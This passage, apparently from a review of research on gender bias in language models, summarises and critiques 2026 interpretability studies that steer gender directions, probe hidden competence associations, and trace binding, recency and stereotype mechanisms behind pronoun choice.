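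A correlation also can't show that the gender direction causes the answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested for causation by removing such a direction from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text. When the model had to choose a gender for the person in an image, the share of "female" answers fell from 65 to 30 percent for nurses and from 60 to 40 percent for preschool teachers. Adding the direction raised the share, and a random change of the same size had neither effect. Each occupation had only 20 images, so the fall for nurses amounts to seven answers.

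A model could also have an association that its answers don't show. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations in three small models by measuring how expert a user appears in the model's internal vectors. The user's stated background changed this measure, often without a matching change in the reading level of the answers. However, the average gender difference was not significant, and differences appeared only within particular occupations. The study is therefore stronger evidence that hidden associations can exist than that models generally associate women with lower competence.

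For NLI, the most important question is whether a model can use a stated gender when it conflicts with a stereotype. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied this in ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", and a customer felt energetic because "she had slept deeply". The model must then choose a pronoun for the technician, and three mechanisms lead to three different answers:

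- Binding links the technician to the pronoun in the text and gives "they", which is correct.
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun and gives "she".
- Stereotype relies on the occupation and gives "he".

Trinley and colleagues copied parts of a model's internal state from one sentence to another and checked whether the answer changed as it should under each mechanism. They found evidence of all three mechanisms in the six models they examined most closely. When they combined the three to predict the pronoun probabilities of all ten models, the predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 with the real probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match.

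They describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5 percent of the models' behavior, which is too generous. Binding alone gave a similarity of 0.70 to 0.98, so a high score is easy to get. The more informative result is that leaving out both recency and stereotype usually reduced the similarity most, while leaving out binding made little difference and sometimes improved it.

Binding and stereotype were also hard to separate. Both connect an occupation to a pronoun, and the internal directions that Trinley and colleagues found for them overlapped. They argue that the two use the same attention heads. When they switched off 11 of these heads in the smallest model, its accuracy in repeating the stated pronoun fell from 94 to 16 percent, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. If stereotypes depend on the same heads, switching them off to remove the stereotypes would also damage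 the model's ability to use a gender stated in the text.
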